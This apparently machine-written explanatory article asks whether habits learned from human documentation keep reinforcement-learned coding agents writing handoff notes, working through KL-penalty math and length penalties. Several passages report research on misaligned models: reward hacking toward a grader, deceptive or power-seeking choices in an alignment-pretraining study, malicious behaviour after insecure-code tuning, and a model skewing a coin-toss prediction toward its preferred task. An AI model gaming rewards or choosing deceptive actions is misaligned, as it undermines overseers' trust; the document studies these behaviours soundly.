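# Does pretraining on human documentation keep reinforcement-learned language models writing for later sessions?

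## Notes for later sessions and the reward that does not count them

A handoff note is text that an AI agent writes so that a later run of the agent, or a different agent, can continue its work. Many are written by coding agents, which are large language models that read files, run commands and edit code in a software project over many steps. Their notes are usually progress files saved next to the code. Language models learn from human writing in which such notes are common. Developers then tune the models with rewards that usually depend only on the current task. It is an open question whether learning from human writing keeps models writing for later readers when they get no reward for doing so.

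### How the training works

In pretraining, the first stage of training, developers have a model predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) across an enormous body of text, most of it written by people. The result is a base model, and its tendencies before anyone applies a reward are its pretraining prior. For instance, a base model given the first three entries of a changelog will probably produce a fourth.

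Post-training is all the training after that. It typically includes fine-tuning on examples of good answers, followed by reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task, a procedure scores the attempt, and the training algorithm makes the actions in well-scored attempts more likely. For coding tasks, the score often comes from running tests. Luo, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agent Memory Post-training*, trained small models partly on 11,218 software repairs from 93 code repositories, and used tests to define what counted as a repair.

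An episode is the stretch of activity that one reward calculation covers. In the notation of Luo and colleagues, the return of an attempt $\tau$ is

$$G(\tau)=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\gamma^{t-1}r_t$$

where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, $\gamma$ is a discount factor that can make later rewards count for less, and $T$ is the last step of the episode. Training raises the expected value of $G$. The sum stops at $T$, so a file that the agent leaves behind may save somebody an hour the next day, or waste an hour, and $G$ comes out the same. This is within-episode reward. The alternative is cross-episode credit, where the training algorithm passes reward from later episodes back to actions in earlier ones.

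A session is one run of a deployed model, from an empty context to the end of the run. The model can read only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window, and the contents of that window are lost when the session ends. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, wrote in a post quoted by VentureBeat that "each new session begins with no memory of what came before". In the next session, the model can learn about the last one only through a file or the software around the model.

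A reward that ends with the episode is a property of the training procedure. It does not imply that the trained model disregards everything after the episode, much less that the model cares about what happens then.

### One bug and one progress file

Suppose a coding agent is working on a billing program whose invoice totals are sometimes a cent off. It finds that two functions round at different points, changes one of them, and the tests pass. It has a few hundred tokens left, and a new session will start on refunds tomorrow. The agent can stop here or use the remaining tokens to write a progress file. In the file, it could describe the fault and the fix, and note that an earlier attempt to move the rounding into the database broke the export and that the refunds code probably has the same fault.

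People who run agents over several days want this file. Mishra-Sharma (2026), in *Long-running Claude for scientific computing*, describes one from a project in which Claude built a piece of cosmology software, and compares it to lab notes. He recommends recording the current status, the finished tasks, the known limitations, and above all the approaches that failed and why, because without those entries later sessions try the same dead ends again. One of his sample entries records that a numerical solver could not cope with a set of equations, and which solver replaced it. (The project's standing instructions told Claude to keep the file, so this is no evidence of what a model does unasked.)

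During training, the billing agent receives its reward when its fix passes the tests. The reward is the same whether the agent writes a careful progress file, a careless one or none, provided the tokens for the file were spare. If the agent needed those tokens for another test run, writing the file could lower the reward.

### Three kinds of note

Much of the published research on agents' notes is about notes that the reward counts, so we need to separate these from notes it does not count before considering the evidence.

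Early in the billing repair, the agent might save a list of failing tests and open it again twenty steps later. The agent writes and reads this scratch note in the same episode, so if the list helps the repair, the reward reinforces saving it. Training can therefore teach a model to keep notes that help it finish its current task. Luo and colleagues gave their models a workspace of ordinary files that lasted for the whole episode, and counted how often a model stored something, retrieved it and then used it. Models did this in 8.0% of episodes in the first quarter of training and 20.9% in the last.

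Another kind of note appears when the work outgrows the context window. *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?* (Chu, 2026) describes the usual remedy, compaction, in which the model summarises what it has done, the software drops most of the earlier history, and the agent continues from the summary. *CompactionRL* (Li, Hou and colleagues, 2026) makes this step part of training. Its agent continues from its own summary plus, by default, the last two turns. The final task reward applies to the summary as well as to the actions, so the model is still rewarded for a summary written for a new context window if the work that follows succeeds. There was good reason to train the summaries, because with the working agent fixed, success on SWE-bench Verified (a benchmark of real software issues) ranged from 49.0% to 55.5% depending on which model wrote them.

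The progress file for tomorrow's refunds session is different because no reward calculation covers the session that will read it. Only this kind of note is in dispute, and "handoff note" refers to it from here on.

A note's wording and file name don't show whether the reward covers the later work the note is meant to help. Researchers' terms aren't much help either. Chu calls compaction summaries "handoff summaries" and the instance that reads them the "successor", though both belong to one task. One of Luo and colleagues' training environments is a series of six dependent purchases that they call sessions. The environment clears the transcript between purchases, so the model has to save whatever it will need, but all six belong to one episode and the return covers them all. In a follow-up, *Coding Agent Memory Post-Training II* (Luo, Mao and colleagues, 2026), the new context after each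 clearing contains only the path of the file that the model wrote. This closely resembles a new session reading its predecessor's notes, but the reward still covers the whole episode.

An Anthropic post on building software around long-running agents makes a related distinction between compaction, where the same agent continues with a shortened history, and a context reset, where a fresh agent starts with an empty window and a structured handoff from the previous agent. The distinction is useful to engineers, but it doesn't determine whether the handoff counts toward the reward. That depends on whether a bad handoff would lower the reward of the episode in which the model wrote it. For example, if a developer trained a model across resets and scored only the final product, every handoff along the way would still count.

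Even when a reward depends on a model's notes, it can teach the model very little about writing them. *Hy-Memory-30B-A3B* (2026) describes training a model to write long-term memory, where something saved in an early session may matter only when a much later question depends on it. Most writes therefore get no direct evidence for or against them. Giving every write the final score doesn't fix this, the paper points out, because irrelevant writes then share the reward and correct ones are penalized for mistakes made elsewhere. The billing agent has even less to learn from, because it gets no signal at all about the next day.

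### The two views

One view is that the habit of writing for later sessions survives reinforcement learning. On this view, a model has seen so many changelogs, handover notes and comments for the next maintainer that it routinely writes a progress file at the end of a job. Tuning on bug fixes teaches it to fix bugs and leaves its other habits mostly unchanged, so it keeps writing for later sessions without being rewarded for it. Luo and colleagues don't argue for this view, but they supply a premise for it: the model they started from already gave higher probability to ordinary file operations than to purpose-built memory tools.

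The billing agent may write its file out of a habit of producing a certain kind of text, since finished work in its training text usually comes with such a file. Or it may choose its actions partly for their effect on tomorrow's outcome, which is closer to having a goal. Both could be called "acting for later sessions", but evidence of the habit does not show that the agent has the goal.

The opposing view is that tuning gradually removes any behaviour that earns no reward within the episode. The closest statement of this view is an essay on the forum LessWrong, *We need to RL less*. It argues that developers now apply so much optimisation pressure to programming and other capabilities that no slack remains in the models, and that an obsession with "completing their task" replaces their values and drives. For models prone to reward hacking, it says, completing the task means doing whatever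 they think will get a good score from the grader. If the essay is right, notes for later sessions seem an obvious candidate for removal, but this extends an argument about values and drives in general to a new case.

In *Connect the Dots*, Chen, Shi and colleagues (2026) want agents that solve a long series of related tasks in one environment and improve as they go by keeping notes on what they have found. They observe that ordinary training teaches a model to solve each task from scratch, which "appears misaligned" with that ability, so they built a training scheme that counts future rewards as well as immediate ones. Their claim is weaker than the claim that ordinary training erodes the skill, because a skill that training never exercises may stay where pretraining left it unless something in training works against it.

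The two views differ on what reinforcement learning does to behaviour that it neither rewards nor penalises. If the habit survives, a model's tendency to write unrequested progress files should stay near its starting level as training on isolated tasks continues. If training weakens the habit, the tendency should fall, presumably fastest where the files take up tokens that the task could use. Testing only a finished model gives weak evidence for either view, because its developers may have shown it examples of good progress files or rewarded compaction-style summaries, and the habit may have generalised from that training.

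### Rate, usefulness and price

Three measurements keep the discussion honest.

The note rate is how often a model writes a handoff note without being asked. If the billing agent has 100 similar bugs to fix, no instruction to keep a file, and leaves a note after 92 of them, its note rate is 92%. The rate excludes notes the model was told to write. Similarly, Luo and colleagues' count of scratch notes excludes the file that their set-up requires at every change of context.

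Note usefulness is how much better a successor does with the note than without it:

$$U = S_{\text{with note}} - S_{\text{without note}}$$

where $S$ is the successor's success rate (or its speed, or its cost with the sign reversed) on the same task from the same state of the code. Suppose that 50 sessions start on the refunds bug with the billing agent's files and 31 succeed, while 30 of 50 succeed without them. Usefulness is then two percentage points, which with samples this small is indistinguishable from nothing. It isn't hard to see how that could happen. The files may restate the task and announce that all tests pass, and leave out the failed database change, which was the one thing the next session could not work out quickly for itself. Usefulness can also be negative, since a successor that trusts a false statement in the note inherits the error.

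*Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (2026) compares one agent that keeps its whole history with a chain of agents that each inherit a 300-character note, and calls the difference the handoff loss. This loss shows how far the notes fall short of perfect memory, but not how much they help compared with having no note, so a note can lose most of what its writer knew and still be very useful.

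The note price is how much present reward a model gives up to write the note. The billing agent's note price was zero because it wrote its files with tokens it had no other use for. With a smaller allowance, writing the file might mean skipping a last test run, which might lower the chance of a passing fix from 80% to 74%. An agent that still writes the file then gives up six percentage points. If the billing agent stops writing the file as soon as the allowance shrinks, it has a high note rate when it has tokens to spare, close to zero usefulness, and a note price of zero throughout. Someone who looked only at the note rate would have concluded that the agent cared a good deal about its successor.

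Something like the first half of this has happened in practice. Cognition's *Rebuilding Devin for Claude Sonnet 4.5* (2025) describes adapting Devin, the company's coding agent, to that model, which frequently wrote summaries and notes to the file system without prompting. When Cognition tried relying on those notes instead of its own memory systems, performance fell, partly because the model would paraphrase the task and leave out important details. Cognition compared the notes with a better memory system, not with having no notes, so the result shows that they were insufficient but not that they were useless. In some cases the agent spent more tokens on the summaries than on solving the problem.

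Writing those tokens may have made the agent's current work worse. Even if it did, that would not prove that the model gives weight to the later session, because a clumsy habit can also hurt the work. A sharper test would hold the loss fixed and change whether anyone will read the note. For example, the billing agent could be told that the company is scrapping the program tonight and that no refunds session will follow. If it writes the same file and gives up the same six points, it was writing out of habit.

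## What human text teaches a model about writing for later readers

If the billing agent writes its progress file out of habit, it most likely learned the habit in pretraining, from similar files that people wrote for one another. Programmers attach short commit messages to saved changes, introduce projects to newcomers in READMEs, list each version's changes in changelogs, and explain lines of code in comments. Operations staff write runbooks (step-by-step instructions for handling known faults), scientists keep laboratory notebooks, and nurses write up their patients for the next shift.

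Of these, the shift handover is most like a handoff note, because its writer is about to leave, its reader is about to take over, and the work is unfinished. It is probably also among the rarest in training data, because hospitals and factories keep their handovers on private systems. Most runbooks are private too. Documentation of public code is far more plentiful.

### How much of it there is

*StarCoder 2 and The Stack v2* (Lozhkov, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes the training data of StarCoder2, a family of open code models. The source files in 32 popular languages total 1,923 gigabytes. Markdown, the lightly formatted text that programmers use for most READMEs and many changelogs, makes up 244 gigabytes (12.7%), more than C++ (211) or Python (192). Markdown was only 4.4% of the larger archive the files came from. Its share rose because cleaning removed most of the HTML and JavaScript,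 so the amount of documentation in a model's training data depends on how its developers clean the data as well as on how much people write.

Markdown is a loose proxy for writing meant for later readers, because it includes tutorials and essays that don't hand over any work and leaves out the comments inside code files. The StarCoder2 data also contain discussions of bugs, manuals from software websites, and pull requests, in which a programmer proposes a change and describes it for reviewers. The data include 4.6 million structured Jupyter notebooks, which mix explanatory text with code and its output and are probably the closest public equivalent of a laboratory notebook.

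The filter kept a plain-text file only if its name contained "requirement" or was one of a handful such as "readme", "notes" and "todo", so it kept a file called notes.txt but not one called handover.txt.

### How prediction becomes a habit

For a document made up of the tokens $x_1,\dots,x_n$, the loss that pretraining tries to make small is

$$L=-\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p(x_i\mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})$$

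The formula has no term for notes or readers. Any habit of writing notes comes from the earlier tokens the formula conditions on, which appear after the vertical bar.

Suppose the training text contains many project histories that reach the same point: the code has changed, the version number has gone up, and the project has a changelog. In a fraction $q$ of them a new entry follows. If the model gives an entry the probability $p$, its average loss on that choice is

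$$-q\log p-(1-q)\log(1-p)$$

which is smallest when $p=q$. Training therefore pushes the model's probability of writing an entry towards the rate at which people wrote one in that situation. Once the entry has begun, its first words become part of the context for the rest. A date and a version number make a list of changes likely, and if the earlier entries are terse, the new one will probably be terse too.

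In human text, a bare quiz question, such as one asking for the capital of Peru, is usually followed by an answer or another question, and almost never by a progress file. The model thus learns a different probability of writing a note for each kind of surrounding text. If the billing agent lists the project's files and finds PROGRESS.md, it is much more likely to write a new entry than it would be in a project with no documentation. The rate of note-writing in one repository may therefore be a poor guide to the rate in another.

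This dependence on surrounding text can persist after post-training. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.6 a one-line request for a poem about cats, without the formatting that marks a user's message. The model treated the line as part of a Jupyter notebook file and filled in the technical data that ends such a file, without writing a poem.

The way developers format the training text also affects what a model can learn from it. *StarCoder* (2023), the report on the earlier generation of these models, describes a commit format that puts the old code first, then the commit message, then the new code. A model trained on that sequence learns to predict the message from the old code and the change from the message, so the message works like an instruction. The billing agent has to report on a change it has already made, and this format gives it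 no practice in doing that.

### What the text leaves out

A collection of documents contains the notes people wrote, but a note they skipped leaves at most a blank. *18 Million Links in Commit Messages* (2023) repeats a 2013 finding that about 14% of commit messages in more than 23,000 open-source Java projects were empty, and attributes uninformative messages to voluntary work and time pressure. Cleaning the data can remove even the blanks. Lozhkov and colleagues dropped every pull request whose description had fewer than 20 characters. This is a sensible way to remove poor text, but if 60 of 100 programmers describe their change and 40 write almost nothing, the model trains only on the 60, and every change it sees comes with an explanation.

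The pretraining prior may therefore favour notes more strongly than people's actual behaviour would justify, but the notes won't necessarily be good. *What Makes a Good Commit Message?* (2022) examined about 1,600 messages from five large open-source projects, counting a message as good if it explained both what had changed and why. Around 44% lacked one or the other. A model that predicts such text faithfully will leave out the "what" or the "why" about as often, and the billing agent's successor can't read the "why" off the code. Cognition's complaint that its model's notes left out important details would fit a habit learned from such text, though no experiment connects the two.

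The text also seldom shows anyone deciding whether a note is worth writing. *Improving the Quality of Commit Messages in Students' Projects* (2023) describes an experiment in which students used a modified application that asked them to justify each change. 76% of their messages explained both what had changed and why. The paper concludes that students may well know what belongs in a good message but cut corners when the software does not require one. A model trained on the resulting messages would get both good and lazy examples, but nothing in them would show that the application had asked for a justification or how much time each writer had saved.

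This gap matters most for learning how much present work to give up to write a note. A base model has seen many examples of what notes look like and where they go, but little evidence about this tradeoff. A changelog entry, for example, doesn't show whether its author skipped a last test run to write it.

Most human documentation addresses people who share some background with the writer. "Fix rounding again" is enough for a colleague who remembers the last attempt. A README does address strangers, but it usually describes the project as a whole rather than the state of an unfinished job. A successor that starts from an empty context needs both, and few people have had to write for a competent colleague who forgets everything overnight. Marks and colleagues observe a similar gap in fiction. They list "comfort with lacking persistent memory" among the traits that fictional characters seldom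 show, and suggest that developers add examples of such traits to pretraining data. But this trait concerns an AI's attitude to its own situation, and a model could have it and still write useless notes.

People have recently begun to write for coding agents, which often start work without knowing a project's history. Zarzycki (2026), in *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents*, checked 22,854 popular and active repositories and found instruction files for these agents in 26.3% of them, and in 59.6% of the 89 most popular. Older projects had to add such files late. *Agent READMEs* (2025), which studied 1,925 repositories, found that the first one appeared on average about 1,000 to 1,570 days after the repository was created, depending on the tool. The archive behind The Stack v2 dates from September 2023, so models trained on it can have read very little text of this kind.

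These files fill only part of the gap. They consist mainly of standing rules, such as which tests to run before declaring a job finished, whereas a handoff note has to record what happened yesterday. By Zarzycki's count, 74.0% of their directives come without a reason, and only 10.8% of the repositories cite an incident or other evidence for any of them. (Language models did the classifying, and a human reviewer agreed with their topic labels only about half the time, so the finer breakdowns deserve some caution.)

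AI agents wrote some of this text. Of the instruction sets that Zarzycki studied, 17.7% began in a commit marked as involving an AI agent, and 24.5% of all commits that touched the files had such a marker. The markers don't show which words the agent wrote. Still, as such files enter later training data, a new base model may learn to write notes partly by imitating older, post-trained models. A high rate of note-writing in a 2026 base model would then be weaker evidence about the effect of human documentation than the same rate in a 2023 base model.

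### Whether pretraining tendencies outlast post-training

Developers can preserve pretraining tendencies with a KL penalty, which penalizes the model for moving its output probabilities away from those of a reference model. Marks and colleagues give a different reason to expect the tendencies to last. Under their persona selection model, pretraining teaches a language model to predict many writers and characters, and post-training then selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. Each training example acts as evidence about what sort of character the Assistant is.

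Proponents of the persona account rely mainly on experiments with insecure code. When researchers train a model to write code with security holes in response to ordinary requests, it also begins to express a wish to harm people in conversations unrelated to code. This wider change does not appear if the training prompts explicitly ask for insecure code. On the persona account, the results differ because sabotaging code unasked is evidence of a malicious character, while writing insecure code on request is evidence only of following instructions.

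Applied to notes, the argument could support either of the two views about unrewarded habits, depending on which habits accompany the rewarded behaviour in human writing. Rewarding careful repairs would favour the character of a careful engineer, and careful engineers in the training text also keep changelogs. The model might then write notes as often as before, or even more often, without being rewarded for them. But if the reward goes to repairs that merely get past the tests, it favours a character who cuts corners and would presumably skip the progress file.

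The closest parallel in the post is emotional language. Claude models express distress at repeated harmful requests and joy after difficult debugging, and Marks and colleagues know of no way post-training would directly reward this. They also mention Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose expressions of panic while playing Pokémon seemed to go with worse decisions. If they are right about the rewards, habits from human text can persist even when training doesn't reward them, and sometimes when they hurt performance. But this relies on the developers' own judgement of what their training rewards, and they give no count of such expressions before and after reinforcement learning.

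Another of their experiments suggests the opposite. They had Claude Sonnet 4.5 continue a message in which a user tosses a coin to choose between a task the model prefers and one it tends to avoid. The model completed the user's sentence with the result that led to its preferred task 88% of the time, and with the other result 1% of the time. Across fifty versions of the test, the base model typically gave the two results near-even odds. Post-training targeted the model's replies but also changed its predictions about a user's coin toss, so we should be cautious about assuming that tuning on bug fixes leaves other habits unchanged.

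Marks and colleagues expect that much more post-training could make models less like their base models, although they did not find their account a worse guide during 2025, when post-training grew substantially. Anthropic raises the same worry about longer and more intensive training in *persona selection model*, the shorter version of the post.

#### A controlled change to the pretraining data

*Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) is the best source of direct evidence that pretraining text has a lasting effect on a model. The researchers trained models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch and varied only what the training text said about AI systems. One model was trained on ordinary web text, and another on text with most discussion of AI filtered out. Two more were trained on the ordinary text plus about 1% of synthetic documents, which showed AI systems behaving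 badly for one model and well for the other.

They then gave the models 4,174 scenarios, each with two possible actions, one of them misaligned (deceptive or power-seeking, for instance). On scenarios covered by the synthetic documents, the ordinary base model chose the misaligned action 45% of the time. Filtering lowered this to 31%, and adding the good examples lowered it to 9%. The bad examples raised it to 51%. On scenarios the documents had not covered, the good examples lowered the rate from 40% to 6%, but the bad ones had no effect.

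All four models went through the same post-training: fine-tuning on 2.15 million conversations, then direct preference optimisation, which trains on pairs of better and worse answers. With a system prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour, the model pretrained with good examples chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the ordinary model. So changing about 1% of the pretraining text still had a clear effect after post-training, even though the fine-tuning stage alone included 150,000 safety examples.

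Post-training sometimes reversed the difference, leaving the model trained on the bad examples less misaligned than the ordinary model. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may have made that behaviour easier to correct in post-training. Pretraining can therefore influence the final model without passing on the same tendency, and a model trained on more handover notes would not necessarily end up writing more of them.

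The experiment is a fairly distant analogy for writing notes. The synthetic documents described what AI systems do, often with reasons, whereas a changelog contains no claims about AI. The models chose between two written options and were too weak for the long tasks that would need a progress file. Most importantly, Tice and colleagues did not test reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which can score a bug fix by running tests, and their post-training had no equivalent of a reward that ends with the episode.

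Their results on timing may carry over more easily. When they added the good examples only in the final 1% of base-model training, the post-trained model chose the misaligned action 15.2% of the time, compared with 13.2% when the examples appeared throughout. If the same holds for note-writing, a modest batch of handover documents late in pretraining might have nearly as much effect as documentation spread across the whole corpus.

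#### Habits that reinforcement learning starts from

In *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to train two small base models, Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, on Countdown. In this number puzzle, the player combines given numbers with basic arithmetic to reach a target. Both models started with similarly low scores and were trained in the same way for 250 steps. Qwen finished at about 60% and Llama at about 30%.

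Gandhi and colleagues traced the gap to habits the models had before reinforcement learning. Qwen already tended to check its results, abandon failing approaches, set subgoals and work backwards from the target, and Llama did these things much less. When the researchers first fine-tuned Llama on examples of such reasoning, it caught up during reinforcement learning, even if every example reached a wrong answer. Fine-tuning on padding of the same length did not help. Further pretraining on 8.3 million tokens of mathematical text rich in these habits had a similar effect, while a control set without them produced little improvement. Gandhi and colleagues argue that reinforcement learning can amplify only behaviour that appears in successful attempts.

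So pretraining supplies the behaviour that reinforcement learning works with. But how often a habit appears in the corpus may be a poor guide to how often the model shows it, because checking and backtracking were infrequent even in the mathematical training text the researchers sampled. For the same reason, the 12.7% figure for Markdown can't be used to estimate how often a model will write notes.

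In the same experiment, training strengthened checking and backtracking in models that had learned all four habits, while the two less helpful habits, subgoal-setting and working backwards, declined. But when Llama had learned only backtracking and one of those two, the less helpful habit persisted. So whether a less helpful habit survived training varied with the mixture of habits the model had learned.

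The way Qwen checked its work also changed during training. Earlier, the model wrote remarks as it checked, such as that a product was too high. Later it still checked, trying one combination after another until it found the answer, but it no longer wrote the remarks, although nobody had penalised them.

The model uses all of these habits before it gives its answer, so each can affect the score. The billing agent, by contrast, writes its progress file after the last test passes, when it could simply stop.

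## What a reward that ends with the episode does to a note

Whether training changes the billing agent's progress file depends on how much writing the file reduces reward within the episode and how strongly training keeps the model close to its earlier behaviour. For one common form of reinforcement learning, which maximises reward minus a KL penalty, a short calculation shows how these two factors combine.

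### The optimum under a KL penalty

Let $x$ stand for a whole attempt at a task, including every token the model writes. The reference model, usually a frozen copy of the model from the start of reinforcement learning, produces that attempt with probability $\pi_0(x)$. The model in training produces it with probability $\pi(x)$, and the attempt earns the within-episode reward $R(x)$. The aim is to find the $\pi$ that maximises

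$$J(\pi)=\sum_x \pi(x)R(x)-\beta\sum_x \pi(x)\log\frac{\pi(x)}{\pi_0(x)}$$

The first sum is the average reward. The second is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the two models behave identically and grows as their behavior differs more. The positive coefficient $\beta$ sets how much reward is needed to offset a given divergence from the reference model, so a larger $\beta$ keeps the trained model closer to it.

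Fan (2026), in *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens*, derives the maximum in a few lines. The probabilities must add up to one, so Fan adds the term $\lambda(1-\sum_x\pi(x))$, where $\lambda$ is a Lagrange multiplier, and sets the derivative with respect to each $\pi(x)$ to zero:

$$R(x)-\beta\left(\log\frac{\pi(x)}{\pi_0(x)}+1\right)-\lambda=0$$

Solving for $\pi(x)$ gives

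$$\pi^*(x)=\frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_0(x)\,e^{R(x)/\beta}$$

where $Z$ collects everything that is the same for all attempts and makes the probabilities add up to one. The objective is strictly concave, so this is its only maximum. The new probability of an attempt is proportional to its old probability times $e^{R/\beta}$. If one attempt earns 0.1 more than another, its relative probability grows by a factor of about 2.7 when $\beta=0.1$, and by about 22,000 when $\beta=0.01$.

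*Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) traces this result to control theory work by Kappen in 2005 and Todorov in 2007, and says that language model research largely rediscovered it.

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, interpret the same equation as an update of beliefs. The reference model is the prior. The evidence is the supposition that the attempt is good, and its likelihood is $e^{R/\beta}$ (they assume rewards of zero or less, which keeps this a valid probability). Bayes' rule multiplies prior by likelihood and divides by $Z$. An attempt with a high reward gains probability, as a hypothesis does when it fits the evidence. Two attempts with the same reward have the same likelihood, so their relative probabilities stay the same as in the prior. In the paper's example of a dialogue system that must never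 curse, the target distribution gives no probability to text with curse words and keeps all other text in its original proportions.

### The odds of writing a note

Take two attempts at the billing repair that are identical except that one ends with a progress file, which lowers the reward by a fixed amount $c$. Dividing one probability by the other removes $Z$:

$$\frac{\pi^*(\text{note})}{\pi^*(\text{no note})}=\frac{\pi_0(\text{note})}{\pi_0(\text{no note})}\;e^{-c/\beta}$$

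If every note lowers the reward by the same $c$, this factor also applies to the overall odds of writing one, provided attempts with and without notes are otherwise equally successful. When $c=0$ the factor is 1, so a note that doesn't affect the reward keeps its prior odds. *Potential emergence in LLM agents* (2026) derives the general version, in which the optimum keeps the reference model's proportions among all attempts that earn the same reward. Notes that don't affect the reward therefore keep the same mix of contents as well as the same frequency, and the share of them that leaves out the reason for a change doesn't fall.

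The numbers in the table are illustrative, and none were measured. The reference model writes a note 60% of the time, which is odds of 1.5, and a passing fix earns a reward of 1. In the last two rows, cross-episode credit passes back a later benefit of $b=0.10$ at a weight of 0.6. The net gain is $0.6\times0.10-0.02=0.04$, which replaces $-c$ in the exponent.

| Cost $c$ | Credited benefit | $\beta$ | Factor on the odds | New odds | Note rate |
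|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | any | 1 | 1.5 | 60% |
| 0.02 | none | 0.1 | 0.82 | 1.23 | 55% |
| 0.02 | none | 0.01 | 0.14 | 0.20 | 17% |
| 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.1 | 1.49 | 2.24 | 69% |
| 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.01 | 54.6 | 81.9 | 99% |

The prior preserves notes that don't reduce the reward, however weak the anchor is. If a note reduces the reward by $c$, the prior preserves it only while $\beta$ is large relative to $c$. At $\beta=0.01$, a reduction of about 0.0125, just over 1% of the reward for a passing fix, is enough to halve the note rate. As $\beta$ approaches zero, so does the note rate for any positive $c$.

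A strong habit of writing notes survives a penalty that nearly eliminates a weaker one. Suppose the billing project has a PROGRESS.md with many entries, and the reference model would add another entry 98% of the time. With $c=0.02$ and $\beta=0.01$, the rate falls only to 87%.

So far, writing a note has meant a sure deduction from the reward, but it may instead lower the chance of success. In the earlier case of the skipped test run, the chance of a passing fix drops from 80% to 74%. If the failures come from the model's own choices, the optimum moves probability towards passing attempts, with or without a note, until nearly all attempts pass. Notes are then at a disadvantage only because slightly fewer of the reference model's attempts with a note passed. For small $\beta$, the odds of a note fall by a factor of 0.74/0.80, and the note rate goes from 60% to 58%. A sure deduction of 0.06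 at $\beta=0.01$ would cut it to 0.4%. At this ideal optimum, an explicit penalty therefore reduces note-writing much more than a modest drop in success does. If the failures came from something outside the model's control, such as an unreliable server, the six-point drop would have the same effect as the sure deduction.

The billing agent writes its file after the tests have passed, when most of the reward is already secure. *A Subgoal-driven Framework for Improving Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) gives a single-step formula that multiplies an action's old probability by $e^{Q/\beta}$, where $Q$ is the reward the agent can still expect after that action, minus any later KL penalties. The values of $Q$ for writing the file and for submitting differ only by the penalty for the extra step.

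### How strong the anchor is in practice

Published KL coefficients are closer to the weak anchor in the table than to the strong one. *AiXapply* (2026), which trains small models to merge suggested edits into source files, uses a default of 0.01. *Learning Agent-Compatible Context Management for Long-Horizon Tasks* (2026) uses 0.006 to train a model that manages another agent's context. With $\beta=0.006$ and $c=0.02$, the illustrative note rate would fall from 60% to 5%. The same training run also has a token penalty of 0.8, which belongs to a group of process rewards weighted by 0.1. If the weight multiplies the penalty, each penalty subtracts 0.08 from the reward, about thirteen times the KL coefficient.

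These comparisons are rough, because many algorithms rescale rewards before using them. Golubev, Trofimova and colleagues (2025), in *Training Long-Context, Multi-Turn Software Engineering Agents with Reinforcement Learning*, sample ten attempts at each problem, then rescale each reward by subtracting the group's average and dividing by its standard deviation. Suppose all ten attempts pass, but five contain a note and earn 0.98 instead of 1. After rescaling, the attempts without a note score +1 and those with one score −1. A group with five passes and five failures gets the same scores. The 0.02 penalty for a note therefore affects training as strongly in the first group as a failed repair does in the second.

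The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), on the coding model from the company behind the Cursor editor, drops the division by the standard deviation because it gives small differences in behaviour far too much weight when every attempt in a group is equally correct. *FrogNano* (2026), on a small coding agent, instead discards groups whose attempts all had the same task result before the length penalty, so a group of ten passing attempts can't teach the model to leave out notes.

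Training may also not reach the ideal that the formula describes. Fan notes that practical algorithms optimise approximations of the objective, and Korbak and colleagues concede that their account offers little guidance for choosing settings. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) reports that explicit KL penalties often make little difference compared with stopping training once the model has moved a certain distance from its starting point. Early stopping also keeps the model near the reference, but according to the paper, the formal Bayesian result probably does not hold for it.

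Theory and practice are likely to differ most when the anchor is weak. In theory, as $\beta$ shrinks, the optimum concentrates on the best-scoring attempts but keeps the reference model's proportions among them, so a free note still appears 60% of the time. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes the qualitative prediction that a real model which cannot represent this target exactly will tend to settle on a few valid outputs instead. Such a model might write a free note almost always or almost never. If developers train without any KL penalty, the theoretical guarantee no longer applies.

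A KL penalty protects the pretraining prior only to the extent that the prior survived earlier stages of training. Korbak and colleagues take the pretrained model as the reference, but reinforcement learning on coding tasks usually starts from a model that has already been fine-tuned. Golubev and colleagues first fine-tuned their model on 6,548 successful attempts. KwaiKAT's *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026), on a coding model from the Chinese video company Kuaishou, describes scoring potential training examples on several qualities, including how minimal their code changes are. If fine-tuning on such examples halves the note rate before reinforcement learning begins, a KL penalty will protect the halved rate.

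### Where the costs come from

In *Training the Whole Agent, Not Just the Model* (2026), the agent selects source changes for a patch, and the grader applies the patch in a fresh container and runs the tests there. A progress file left out of the patch has no effect on the result, however good or bad it is. But the agent has to write the file before it submits, which takes tokens and usually a turn (one round of action and response).

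#### Length penalties

Several training reports describe a penalty for those tokens or turns. Golubev and colleagues subtract nothing below a threshold number of turns. Beyond it, the penalty grows linearly, reaching 1, the whole reward for a passing fix, at the maximum. With a threshold of 40 turns and a maximum of 80 (again illustrative numbers), each turn past the fortieth reduces the reward by 0.025. Writing a note therefore brings no penalty at the end of a short repair but reduces the reward at the end of a long one, when later sessions presumably need notes most.

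FrogNano uses a logarithmic penalty, which has the opposite effect. A completed, successful attempt of $n$ tokens gets a reward of 1 up to an allowance $N$, and $1-\alpha\ln(n/N)$ beyond it, where $\alpha$ sets the strength of the penalty. If $\alpha$ were 0.1, adding a 400-token file to an attempt of 2,000 tokens, already past the allowance, would lower the reward by about 0.018. Adding the same file to an attempt of 20,000 tokens would lower it by about 0.002. The length penalty doesn't apply to failed attempts.

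Cursor's penalty also flattens out. It combines the tokens for thinking, tool use and the final message with the numbers of tool calls and turns into a measure of effort $u$, and subtracts

$$C(u)=\frac{(1+ku)^{1-q}-1}{k(1-q)}$$

where $k$ and $q$ set the curvature. The slope is $(1+ku)^{-q}$, so each extra unit of effort costs less as the job gets longer. Cursor wants the model to be quick on easy requests and to think longer on hard ones. A side effect is that a progress file costs most after a small fix, where it is probably least needed.

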